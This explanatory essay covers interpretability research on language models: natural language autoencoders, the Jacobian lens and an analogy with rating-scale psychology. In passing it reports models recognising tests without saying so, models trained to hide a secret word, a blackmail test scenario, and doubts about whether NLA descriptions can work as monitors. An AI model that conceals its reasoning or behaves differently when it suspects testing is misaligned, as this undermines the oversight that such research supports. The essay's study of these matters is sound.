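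Unmodified copies do this badly, and the verbalizer writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began with supervised training. They cut off snippets of text at random points, recorded the activation at the last token, and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to guess from the text what a language model would be "thinking about" there. They then trained the verbalizer to write the guess from the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the guess. Claude never saw the activations, so its guesses described the text.

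In the second stage, the verbalizer describes more activations and the reconstructor tries to rebuild them from the descriptions, without using Claude's guesses. Through reinforcement learning (training by reward), the verbalizer learns to favour descriptions that lead to smaller errors, while the reconstructor adjusts to reduce its own errors. A penalty limits how far the verbalizer drifts from the way it wrote after the first stage. Neither model's training directly rewards true descriptions.

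The usual score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

Here *h̄* is the average activation. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the reconstructor does no better than always guessing the average. Suppose there were only two activations, each a single number, 10 and 30. Their average is 20, so each has a squared distance of 100 from it. If the reconstructor returns 16 and 24, each squared error is 36, and the FVE is 1 − 36/100 = 0.64. Anthropic's NLAs typically scored 0.3 to 0.4 after supervised training and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end. Errors can be fairly large even at a score of 0.6 to 0.8, since the 16 in the example is more than halfway from 10 to the average.

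### Evidence that the descriptions are informative

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained NLAs for three Claude models and tested whether someone could use the descriptions to recover facts that the activations probably contained, such as traits of the user. Scores improved over training, though sometimes only slightly, as when Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86% on one classification test. They note that a language model with the full text would probably do well on all these tests, so the improvement doesn't show that the descriptions reveal anything beyond the text.

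Their case studies are better evidence of that. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case it replied in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response had not. In another case, Opus reported the correct answer to a sum, 491, although a rigged calculator had returned 492. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and was relying on that answer. An attribution graph, which estimates how much different internal features contribute to an output, supported this account.

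The descriptions also suggested that Claude often recognised tests without mentioning it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of this on 26% of problems in a coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. The signs became more common when researchers steered the model towards awareness of being tested, and tended to become rarer when they made the prompts more realistic. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* replies that a state representing "this prompt looks artificial" would respond to these changes in the same way. The manipulations are good evidence that some relevant state exists, but they don't establish that it is a belief about being tested.

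Work on models with secret words addresses the worry about text inversion. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used models trained to conceal the word "moon", "ship" or "snow". The descriptions named the secret word at 14% to 27% of token positions, although the verbalizers had trained only on the original models. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from those of the model with the secret and asked the verbalizer to describe the difference. This recovered the word for most models. The most informative positions came before the user's message, where there were no hints, so it is less likely that the verbalizer only guessed the word from hints in the model's replies.

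### Editing a description to change the output

An NLA also allows a causal test, because the reconstructor can turn an edited description into a steering vector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", and the model usually completed the rhyme with "rabbit". The description at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout, along with related words such as "carrots" (which became "cheese"), and passed both versions through the reconstructor *R*:

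$$\Delta = R(z_{\text{edited}}) - R(z_{\text{original}})$$

They then added a multiple of Δ to the model's activation at that point. With enough steering, the model stopped using "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". But the edit worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd. Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked consistently on Claude Haiku 3.5 at a layer where earlier research had located rhyme planning.

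The mouse vector might simply make the word "mouse" more likely, as a bread vector does with "bread". A second experiment makes this explanation less plausible. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. The researchers edited the descriptions to say that even numbers were penalised. Steering with the resulting vector produced more odd numbers than steering with a random vector, even though the edit didn't mention odd numbers. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Claude's public interface.

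Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured the model's belief about the reward. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* suggests a weaker reading: the vector affects the model much as an extra sentence in the prompt would. The model would then respond to the edit whether the original state was a belief, a record of the instructions or a tendency to give certain answers.

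A successful edit is also more direct evidence about the reconstructor than about the verbalizer. It shows that the reconstructor turns "penalised" into a vector with roughly the effect an English speaker would expect. This could be true even if much of the original description were false. The rabbit description did contain false statements, such as a quoted line about "wearing my white jacket" that appeared nowhere in the prompt.

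### What the descriptions get wrong

Inventions like the white jacket are common. In descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations, about 64% of statements about the theme of a text were plausible, compared with 28% of statements about particular people or things and 24% of those about details. Most of the false statements were related to the text. For example, one description of a passage on Korean historical records named a real chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

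The rate of false statements stayed roughly flat during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to find the false statements by deleting one statement at a time and measuring how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, deleting true statements worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and deleting false but related statements worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones. The pattern was too noisy to help much in judging any single statement, so they recommend looking for themes and placing more trust in statements that recur across neighbouring tokens. These results cover only statements about the text, which anyone can check, so the error rate for statements about the model's own processing remains unknown.

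Another researcher independently developed a method similar to the NLA, the cycle-consistent activation oracle, and saw similar errors. The model is first trained like an activation oracle, then trained to write descriptions from which a second model can rebuild the activation. For Qwen3-8B, these descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. But for a problem about Alice giving away apples, one description had Sarah giving away marbles. The descriptions also left out information in the activations. In arithmetic problems with two-digit answers, a probe could always read the first digit from the activation, but only about half of the descriptions included that digit and none gave the full answer.

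### Training an NLA on false guesses

If reconstruction pushed descriptions towards the truth, it should correct a verbalizer that started out writing falsehoods. Researchers tested this in 2026 by training NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's code, changing only the initial guesses that Claude wrote.

They first added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every guess. After the supervised stage, the verbalizer reliably ended its descriptions this way. Reinforcement learning removed the sentence completely in fewer than 100 steps, or about 12% of that stage. This makes sense because descriptions were limited to 150 tokens, and a sentence repeated for every activation takes up space without helping the reconstructor tell activations apart.

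The researchers next asked Claude to express a love of Carthage in its guesses. These remarks were harder to separate from the useful material, but they mostly disappeared too. After 200 steps, 0.6% of descriptions mentioned Carthage. At the end, two of 1,000 did, and neither expressed fondness for it (one was about Carthage College).

In the third experiment, they told Claude to write statements related to the text but entirely false. To judge the results, they had Claude Opus 4.8 split the descriptions for 1,000 new snippets into separate claims. It scored each claim against the snippet from 0 (false) to 1 (true), with generous partial credit, and skipped claims it couldn't check.

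| Initial guesses | FVE after supervised training | Final FVE | Plausibility after supervised training | Final plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The NLA with the false start reached nearly the same reconstruction score as the ordinary NLA, although 99.3% of what it wrote was still implausible. Reinforcement learning reduced that share by less than one percentage point. It also cut the ordinary NLA's plausibility score by almost two-thirds.

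Plausibility here means truth about the text, which isn't quite the same as truth about the activation. If the model misread a text, a description could wrongly say that the text is about dogs and still be right about the activation. But Qwen can't have misread nearly everything, so most of these statements were probably false of the activations too. The absolute numbers may not apply to larger models. Qwen2.5-7B is small and dated, the researchers used a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's set-up, and even their ordinary NLA produced much less plausible descriptions than the one for Opus 4.6. The Opus 4.6 NLA had a lower FVE, about 0.61, which is another sign that a good reconstruction score doesn't guarantee true descriptions.

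### Why a false description can work

To reconstruct an activation accurately, the verbalizer and reconstructor only need to share a code. Suppose the verbalizer writes "hot" for an activation that represents 30 degrees and "freezing" for one that represents minus 5, and the reconstructor has learned to turn each word back into its activation. If we swap the two words in both models, the verbalizer writes "freezing" for 30 degrees, the reconstructor turns "freezing" back into the activation for 30 degrees, and the score is the same.

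This works for any one-to-one relabelling π of the descriptions. If the new verbalizer is *V′(h) = π(V(h))* and the new reconstructor is *R′(z) = R(π⁻¹(z))*, then

$$R'(V'(h)) = R(\pi^{-1}(\pi(V(h)))) = R(V(h)).$$

Ten descriptions allow 10!, or 3,628,800, such codes. Each preserves the same information about the activation, so someone who knew the code could identify the content from the description, but someone who read it as ordinary English would usually get the content wrong. The Carthage sentence disappeared because it carried no information, but a false statement can carry a lot if it varies with the activation.

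The false-start NLA probably didn't learn a simple swap. Even when Claude was writing falsehoods, it nearly always quoted the last words of the snippet correctly, and the last word matters a great deal for reconstruction. The researchers trained another NLA on only the final passage of each guess, which deals with the last word, and it reached an FVE of 0.67. A passage could quote that word correctly and still count as false because of what it said about the word. Much of the score may therefore come from a few correct quotations, and the verbalizer could invent the rest. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* gives a similar example, in which a description says that a state responds to words like "sorry" and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The part about "sorry" may be enough to rebuild the activation, so the part about softening bad news could be false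 without making the reconstruction worse.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, October 2026) found that a single false claim in a description barely increases the reconstruction error. Denamganaï used the reconstructor from one of Anthropic's released NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B to turn competing descriptions into activations and see which came closest to the real one. The NLA's own description beat descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It beat versions of itself with one altered claim, such as "copyright" for "trademark", only 60.2% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Altering a claim increased the error by 0.06 degrees on average, while lightly rewording the description without changing its meaning increased it by 1.78 degrees.

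The 60.2% figure depends on Denamganaï's assumption that the NLA's original description is true. That assumption may often be wrong, since descriptions from a similar NLA for the same model had a plausibility of only 7.6%. If the original claim was already false, there is no reason to expect a more accurate reconstruction from it than from another false claim. The result would be stronger if he had first checked the original claims against the conversations. Still, the errors are small, which suggests that reconstruction is a very insensitive test of individual statements.

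### Quine's rival translations

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine raised a similar problem about human languages. He imagined a linguist who hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit", "undetached rabbit part" or "stage in the life of a rabbit". Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts. In his thesis of the indeterminacy of translation, Quine concluded that two complete translation manuals could fit everything the speakers would ever say and yet disagree, with no further fact to make one of them right. Demichelis (2026) argues in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* that machines also face a version of the "gavagai" problem.

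Like Quine's manuals, the rival codes of an NLA all fit the same evidence, in this case the reconstruction score. But the score is only part of the available evidence. Anyone can also compare a description with the text that produced the activation, which is how the researchers discovered that the false-start NLA was writing falsehoods. Quine's manuals are supposed to survive every such comparison. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes a related problem in interpretability, underdetermination, in which incompatible explanations fit all the available evidence and only further assumptions can decide between them. The false-start NLA isn't a case of this either, because comparing its descriptions with the text exposes its falsehoods.

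A researcher can also intervene on an activation, while Quine's linguist can only observe and question the speakers. The swapped code describes 30 degrees as "freezing" and minus 5 as "hot". If a researcher edits "freezing" to "hot" and steers the model with the difference between the two reconstructions, the steering will push the model towards minus 5, and the model may start recommending a coat. This is the opposite of what the edit suggests, so the intervention reveals the swap even though the reconstruction score can't.

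Interventions don't rule out every rival interpretation. A state that represents a rabbit and a state that represents the planned word "rabbit" could respond to the mouse edit in the same way. Quine probably would not have accepted interventions as a solution, since he held that even all the physical facts leave translation undetermined. Still, ruling out codes in which "freezing" means "hot" would be a big practical improvement.

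### What could narrow the choice of code

A defender of NLAs can reply that an arbitrary code is possible in theory but unlikely in practice. The two models start with ordinary English, and the training penalty limits how far they drift from it. Causal edits can also reveal words that have the wrong effects. If several separately trained verbalizers gave the same description, it would be hard to explain as a code shared only by one verbalizer and its reconstructor.

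The Qwen experiments suggest that an ordinary-language start helps, since the ordinary NLA ended up about ten times as plausible as the one with the false start, but they also show that it isn't enough to make most statements true. There is better evidence that the words keep something like their usual meanings. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their passages and translated them into French, and the reconstruction scores fell only slightly. Denamganaï had an outside model reword the descriptions, and the typical rewording moved the reconstruction only 2.1% as far as substituting a description of another conversation did. These results count against a code that depends on exact wording, but not against a code made of false statements, because a false statement can be reworded without changing its meaning. For example, "it is freezing" and "the temperature is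 below zero" are equally wrong about a town at 30°C.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues provide further evidence that the descriptions don't use an arbitrary vocabulary. They combined activations, as in "king" minus "man" plus "woman", and asked verbalizers for four models to describe the result. At the most informative position, the descriptions named the expected word, such as "queen", 80% to 87% of the time and almost never mentioned the subtracted word. The verbalizers were trained only on single activations, and a code that assigned words at random would be very unlikely to produce this pattern. But naming a word is easier than saying what a model is doing with it, so the result offers less support for statements about plans or beliefs.

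The evidence from causal edits is still limited. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report two main cases. One worked about half the time, and the other came from a setting that was hard to reproduce. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* proposes running the test routinely. A researcher would edit a single clause of the description and mark it as unverified if the reconstruction didn't change. If it did change, the researcher would steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and compare its behaviour with what the clause predicts.

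No published test seems to check whether separately trained verbalizers agree. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) comes close by scoring descriptions with an independent reconstructor as well as the one that trained alongside the verbalizer. That could reveal a private code between the verbalizer and its own reconstructor, but it wouldn't show whether a second verbalizer would write the same thing. The Qwen experiments offer one informal comparison, on a passage about strength training that broke off at "exer". Both NLAs mentioned exercise and quoted the fragment correctly, but one described marketing for rehabilitation equipment and the other a book. A proper test would also need verbalizers with different starting guesses. If Claude wrote the guesses for all of them, they might agree only because they had learned Claude's habits.

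## Reading an activation by its average effect across contexts

A natural language autoencoder has to learn to describe activations, and it can learn to describe them falsely. Researchers can avoid this problem by calculating which words an activation makes the model more likely to say. But the result may depend on the context. An activation that represents 30 degrees might make the model more likely to say "warm" after a list of cold towns and "cool" after a list of deserts.

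In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) deal with variation between contexts by averaging an activation's effect over many of them. They call their method the Jacobian lens and tested it mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### From an activation to a list of words

Suppose a researcher slightly changes one number in an activation *h* at layer ℓ. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the numbers in the final layer, both at the same token and at later ones. A Jacobian is a table in which each entry gives the change in one final-layer number per unit of change in one number of *h*.

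Gurnee and colleagues calculated Jacobians for 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each, then averaged them over the passages, the positions *t* where the change starts, and the positions *t′* where its effect appears:

$$J_\ell = \underset{\text{passages},\; t \le t'}{\text{average}} \;\; \frac{\partial z(t')}{\partial h(t)}$$

Here *h(t)* is the activation at layer ℓ and position *t*, and *z(t′)* is the final-layer activation at position *t′*. Gurnee and colleagues argue that a Jacobian from one prompt combines a general tendency to make the model say a word and how the model uses the activation in that particular prompt. Averaging across contexts should preserve the general tendency and remove most of the rest.

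To read a new activation, they multiply it by this average and apply the model's usual final step:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U \,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Here *norm* rescales the numbers, *W_U* converts them into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax makes the scores positive and sum to 1. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones the activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later, in a typical context. The logit lens, which Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used, is the same calculation without *J*. The two lenses agree in late layers, but in earlier layers the logit lens often gives nonsense where the Jacobian lens still gives relevant words.

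This toy example has a vocabulary of three words and averages over two contexts. The table shows how much the 30-degree activation would raise or lower each word's score, calculated with each context's sensitivities.

| Word | After cold towns | After deserts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| hot | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| warm | +3 | −3 | 0 |
| cool | −3 | +3 | 0 |

The top word is "warm" in one context and "cool" in the other, but "hot" has the highest average. If we ignore the rescaling, softmax gives "hot" a score of *e*² / (*e*² + 1 + 1), or about 0.79, and the other words about 0.11 each.

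The lens would give this list for the activation in any context, because *J* is fixed once the researchers have calculated it. This consistency is no evidence that the list is right, since a badly chosen table of sensitivities would be just as consistent. The lens measures the effects of tiny changes and assumes that larger changes have proportionally larger effects. It doesn't test the activation by copying it into 1,000 prompts, as a thorough user of Patchscopes might. Gurnee and colleagues had to change the activations to find out whether the lens's words describe what the model is using.

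### What the model says it is thinking of

In the simplest experiment, they asked Sonnet to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" was prominent on the lens's list just before the model gave it as the answer. They repeated this with 14 categories, such as countries and animals, and found that words higher on the list were generally more likely to be the answer. When they replaced the soccer vector with an equally strong rugby vector, the model said it had thought of rugby. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, points out that the edit would have changed nothing if the lens had only been displaying a decision made elsewhere.

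Some agreement between the lens and the answers is unsurprising, since Gurnee and colleagues defined the lens by its effect on words. A more informative test compared the lens vectors with the rest of what the model represents about a concept. They made concept vectors much as Lindsey had, and split each into a part built from 16 lens vectors and a remainder. The lens part contained only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance. Yet swapping that part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers on 59% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so on 5%. Swapping the words' own lens vectors succeeded on 88%. The 5% fell to zero when they also stopped the remainder from restoring the concept to the lens part in later layers. So the model's answers depend heavily on a small part of its activations, and a report could leave out most of the rest.

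They also ran a version of concept injection in which they added the vector for "lightning" only while the model was reading the user's message. The model later named lightning as the injected thought. Across 100 concepts, it named the right one in most trials. The vector didn't make the model say "lightning" earlier in its reply, so it wasn't just a constant push towards the word. However, naming the concept doesn't show that the model can tell an injection from other oddities, which was Singh and colleagues' main objection.

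### Exchanging a spider for an ant

Gurnee and colleagues next looked at concepts that the model uses but does not output. They gave it the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model output "8", and the word "spider" appeared on the lens in the middle layers, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced "spider" with "ant", the answer changed to "6".

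To make the exchange, they put the two words' vectors side by side in a matrix *V* and worked out how much of each the activation contained:

$$c = V^{+}h, \qquad h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big)$$

*V*⁺, the pseudoinverse of *V*, recovers the two amounts, and σ swaps them. If the activation contained 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", it would then contain 1 of "spider" and 5 of "ant". The part of the activation that isn't a combination of these two vectors stays the same.

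One test used 50 questions that each had an unstated middle step. Replacing that step with a random alternative of the same kind made the answer that fit the alternative the model's first choice 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

The spider vector might already include some "8" and the ant vector some "6", in which case swapping them would change the answer without the model going from the animal to its number of legs. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues compared swapping the animals with swapping the numbers directly. The animal swap took effect earlier, by about 17% of the network's depth, which suggests that the model uses the animal before it computes the number.

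A second worry is that the researchers might have found only what the lens was built to find. To check, they made a vector for each unstated concept without the lens, by averaging activations from prompts that implied the concept in different ways. Swapping the part of this vector that could be rebuilt from lens vectors changed the answer on 61% of 90 questions, about as often as swapping the lens vectors directly. Swapping the remainder changed the answer on 28%, and on only 6% when they held the lens part fixed. The lens part again accounted for only about 10% to 15% of the variance.

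### Exchanging France for China

The spider swap changes one answer, so the swapped state might represent an ant, insects in general, or just "has six legs". Gurnee and colleagues narrowed the possibilities by making one swap and asking several questions. They swapped France for China in prompts about France, and Anthropic reports all four answers.

| Question about France | Usual answer | Answer after the swap |
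|---|---|---|
| Capital | Paris | Beijing |
| Language | French | Chinese |
| Continent | Europe | Asia |
| Currency | Euro | Yuan |

Answers such as "Beijing" and "Yuan" are better evidence of content than a report of "China" would be. The China vector by definition makes the model likely to say "China", so that report might follow from the vector as directly as "bread" may follow from a bread vector. "Beijing" and "Yuan" are much harder to explain that way. Each answer requires a different piece of knowledge, yet all are correct for China. A vector that meant only "somewhere in Asia" would explain the answer about the continent but not the one about the currency. On theories that tie content to use, the result is close to the evidence one would want, because one change altered several uses as a change from France to China should.

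The overall success rate was lower than this example suggests. Gurnee and colleagues tested countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions about each. The swap produced the expected answer on 76 of 192 trials, or 40%, and on 101 when they doubled its strength. At normal strength, it succeeded on 42 of 48 country trials and on none of the number-word trials. It worked best when the original concept was strongly present on the lens beforehand. When the swap failed, the model usually gave its original answer, so most failures show that the swap was too weak or missed the relevant state, rather than that the new vector represented something else in the model.

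The experiment is good evidence that different uses share a code for countries, but it can't show how many states use that code. Anthropic also concludes that all four answers come from one shared representation, because an edit to one of several separate copies would have changed at most one answer. This doesn't quite follow, because the researchers made the swap at every token and across a band of layers, which would have changed several copies at once if the copies used the same format.

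### Writing Spanish and calling it French

Swapping a concept in a model's activations can change some uses of that concept but not others. Gurnee and colleagues showed a model Spanish passages that never mentioned the language, and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its activations while it read the question. The model then said the passage was in French, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language, gave "Bonjour" for "hello", and gave the franc as the currency before the euro. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it could still tell when a French sentence had been inserted. Across eight passages, the answers to the questions changed on nearly every trial, while the continuations and the detection of foreign sentences hardly changed.

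The word "Spanish" appeared on the lens about equally often in all these tasks, so its presence didn't show that the model was using it for a particular task. Evidently something outside the swapped vectors also encodes that the passage is Spanish, and the model uses that when it writes.

A report of "French" is therefore a good guide to the state that the researchers edited, but not to the state that controls the writing. Neither "French" nor "Spanish" would fully describe what language the model represents the passage as being in. Kocielnik and colleagues produced a similar gap between reported and actual risk-taking, but here the model's inferences agreed with its report.

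A similar experiment used line length. When the model continues a text, it can break lines at about the right column, although no numbers appear on the lens. When Gurnee and colleagues asked for the length of one line, numbers appeared and the model answered 46. Replacing every count in the forties with one in the sixties changed the answer to 65 but did not change the line breaks. So asking about something the model already represents in one form can lead it to represent the same thing in a form it can report. A number that appears on the lens after a researcher asks for it may not have been there before.

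In a separate experiment, the researchers removed the ten most active lens vectors at each token, except those for words the model was likely to say next. The most extensive version of this removal reduced accuracy on questions with an unstated middle step almost to zero, but the model still did about as well as before at multiple-choice questions and at judging whether a text was positive or negative. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), by Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory of consciousness that inspired the work, compares these results to the division in people between information they can report and use flexibly and processing that runs automatically. It also cautions that people often invent explanations of their mental processes, and that a language model's account of how it added two numbers can have little to do with how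 it did so. The lens vectors may supply the model's answer to "what are you thinking of?" without making it any better at explaining how it thinks.

### What averaging can remove

Dehaene and Naccache call averaging the "conceptual heart" of the method, because it separates what a model is generally ready to report from what happens to affect its words in one context. Averaging makes sense for finding contents that the model could talk about in many settings, but it is less obviously right for finding what an activation represents in the conversation it came from.

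Suppose a user says that "blue" will mean 30 degrees for the rest of the conversation. An activation might then make the model output "blue" whenever the temperature comes up. It would have no such effect in ordinary text, so averaging across contexts would remove most of this meaning. The lens might still show "hot" or "thirty" if the model translates the code into familiar terms, but otherwise its list of words could miss the content entirely. The toy calculation has the same weakness because it removes "warm" and "cool" as if they were noise. That is appropriate if the state represents 30 degrees. But if the state represents the town's temperature relative to the other towns, removing those words discards the best guide to its content.

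The choice of contexts matters too. In the toy example, let *p* be the proportion of contexts that list cold towns. The average effect on "warm" is then

$$3p - 3(1 - p) = 6p - 3,$$

which is greater than the +2 for "hot" when *p* is more than 5/6. A collection of texts mostly about cold places would therefore make the lens read the same activation as "warm".

Gurnee and colleagues found that the lens is fairly robust. A lens built from only ten passages beat the logit lens at finding unstated concepts, and using 1,000 passages improved it modestly. Leaving out the start of each passage, or positions followed by punctuation, made little difference. But these tests covered only ordinary concepts that were known in advance and had single-token names. Such contents should survive averaging, so the tests provide little evidence about contents that exist only in one conversation. They also don't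 show whether a lens built from legal contracts would give the same readings as one built from general text.

### Contents without a word

The lens can only list tokens, and many concepts have no single token. In a test where the model read emails it could use to blackmail an executive, the lens showed "black", which a reader has to recognise as the start of "blackmail". Gurnee and colleagues think this limit explains some of the failed swaps, since the model's representation of a concept may not match the vector for any single token. That could be why number words did so badly, though the model may instead handle small numbers in parts of its activations that the lens doesn't pick up. Either way, the lens would be a poor way to find out whether a state represents exactly 30 degrees.

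Gurnee and colleagues tried to extend the lens to longer words. They asked Claude to write passages that lead naturally to a given word, averaged the model's activations at the point where the word would come next, and subtracted the average for other words. After a statistical correction, this gave vectors for about 12,700 common words. The new lens showed "blackmail" in full. When the researchers used these vectors to swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven, the model changed its answer about the nationality of *Swan Lake*'s composer from Russian to German. Swapping only the first token of each name could not produce this change. But this version of the lens sometimes shows the final answer without the steps before it. It still averages over contexts, and researchers must choose the vocabulary beforehand.

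In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a collection that Anthropic invited, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller and two colleagues point out that a vocabulary may have separate tokens for "Dog", "DOG" and the French "chien", although the model might need only one concept for all three. It may also have no token for a sheepdog, or for a dog as the one acting rather than the one acted on. They therefore distinguish the space that the lens finds from a hypothetical space of concepts that the model actually reasons with, and think the two may only partly match.

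This affects how to read even a clear list of words. After the model read the single word "shark", the lens showed "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". After the model read the names of eight animals, the lens showed many animals it hadn't read yet. Gurnee and colleagues think the words together represent the category, so the list doesn't show that the model was representing each animal separately. Dehaene and Naccache similarly suggest that the roughly 25 lens vectors active at once may be facets of far fewer ideas, perhaps of a single scene.

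### Knowing the word without knowing its role

The lens also doesn't show the model's attitude to what a word names, such as whether it believes or only imagines it. Gurnee and colleagues showed the model some JavaScript and told it to imagine that the code was Python. "Python" rose sharply on the lens, but a probe that tracked the real programming language, using the part of the activations outside the lens vectors, barely moved. Real Python code did move the probe. "Python" was therefore a fair description of what the model was imagining, but not of which language it took the code to be in. Sentences in the past tense strongly moved a probe for tense while "past" stayed far down the lens's list, so a word's low rank also isn't good evidence that the model doesn't represent the property.

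The vector for a single word can even play opposite roles at different depths. In an experiment based on a test that Dehaene and Naccache proposed, the model read about a trip with croissants and the Louvre, then had to name either the country or a different one. Removing the France vector from late layers made the model less likely to say "France" in both tasks. Removing it from earlier layers hardly affected the first task but made the model about five times as likely to say "France" in the second, where it was supposed to name another country. A list that shows only "France" doesn't indicate whether the vector helps the model say the word or avoid it.

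Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens lists items without showing how they relate. For example, "spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to the thought that a spider has eight legs or to a question about whether it does. They also couldn't interpret some of the lists, and the lens shows almost nothing meaningful in the first third of the network. They don't know whether those early layers lack reportable content or hold it in a form the lens can't read.

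Butlin and colleagues also question what the lens words have in common. The researchers found that later parts of the network respond unusually strongly to lens vectors, and took this as a sign of a shared workspace. But a method that selects vectors for their effect on output may well find influential ones even if they work through unrelated mechanisms. This objection is weaker against the country swaps, because selecting for influence would explain why the China vector changes the model's answers, but not why the new answers are correct for China.

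## Why people's ratings of weight and size change with the comparison set

Averaging an activation's effects over many contexts removes the differences between contexts. Psychologists who study people's ratings have more often changed the context on purpose, to find out why the ratings differ. In a typical experiment, someone lifts a series of weights one at a time and rates each from 1, "very light", to 7, "very heavy". People rate a medium weight as fairly heavy when most of the others are light and fairly light when most are heavy. The same happens when people rate the size of squares, the number of dots in a pattern, the sweetness of lemonade and the pleasantness of facial expressions.

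Harry Helson explained these shifts with an adaptation level, a neutral point that moves with experience. In his theory, the rating *R* depends on the distance from that point:

$$R = u\,(\psi - \psi_A)$$

Here ψ is the felt magnitude of the stimulus being judged, ψ_A is the magnitude that feels neutral, and *u* is a constant. The neutral point is a weighted average of the stimulus itself, the stimuli around it and earlier ones. Helson held that context changes how people perceive the stimulus. After an hour of lifting heavy weights, the next one would really feel lighter, much as lukewarm water feels cool to a hand that has just been in hot water.

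S. S. Stevens disagreed, arguing in *Adaptation-Level vs. the Relativity of Judgment* (1958) that context changes only how people use the words. Someone can call a mouse large and an elephant small without thinking that the mouse is the bigger animal. Similarly, a weight could feel the same in both series and still rightly be called "heavy" in one and "light" in the other.

### Asking for ounces instead of "heavy"

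The ratings fit both views, so the dispute called for a different kind of answer from participants. A 5 on a seven-point scale gets its meaning largely from the series, because nobody has learned outside the laboratory which weights count as a 5. But people already have some idea of what an ounce is. Estimates in ounces should therefore stay the same when the series changes if context affects only how people use words like "heavy", but shift if it affects how heavy the weight feels.

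To see how much of the shift in ratings remains when people estimate in ounces instead, we have to express both shifts in the same unit. In an invented example, people give an 8-ounce weight a 5 in a light series, but only a 10-ounce weight gets a 5 in a heavy series. The ratings have shifted by the equivalent of 2 ounces. Another group, estimating in ounces, answers "8 ounces" for the 8-ounce weight in the light series and for an 8.5-ounce weight in the heavy series. Their estimates have shifted by half an ounce, a quarter of the shift in ratings. On the simplest reading, that quarter is perceptual and the rest comes from how people use the rating scale.

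Campbell, Lewis and Hunt (1958) applied the idea to the pitch of tones. They wanted a response scale that was absolute, extensive and "extra-experimentally anchored", meaning that its values were fixed before the experiment and ran well beyond the tones in it. Listeners still judged a tone to be lower when it followed higher ones. Krantz and Campbell used lines in *Separating Perceptual and Linguistic Effects of Context Shifts upon Absolute Judgments* (1961). The comparison set affected estimates in inches, but less than it affected judgments on a relative scale. Stevens therefore seems to have been right about much of the shift, but not all of it.

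The part of the effect that remains may not be perceptual. Most people have only a rough idea of what 8 ounces feels like, and they may use the first few weights in the series to work it out. If so, the experiment has partly reset the supposedly external scale. According to a more recent theory, scale distortion, something similar happens in anchoring, where an estimate moves towards a number that someone has just considered. On this theory, the earlier number changes how people use the scale but not their impression of the object.

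*Anchoring without scale distortion* provides evidence against that explanation. Participants considered an anchor, answered twelve questions involving other values on the same scale, and then made their estimate. The anchor still influenced the estimate, but the last number they considered before estimating had little or no effect. If people were adjusting the scale to fit recent numbers, the latest number should have mattered most. But participants estimated objects' attributes, not sensations, so someone who estimates a lifted weight in ounces might still be adjusting how heavy they take an ounce to be.

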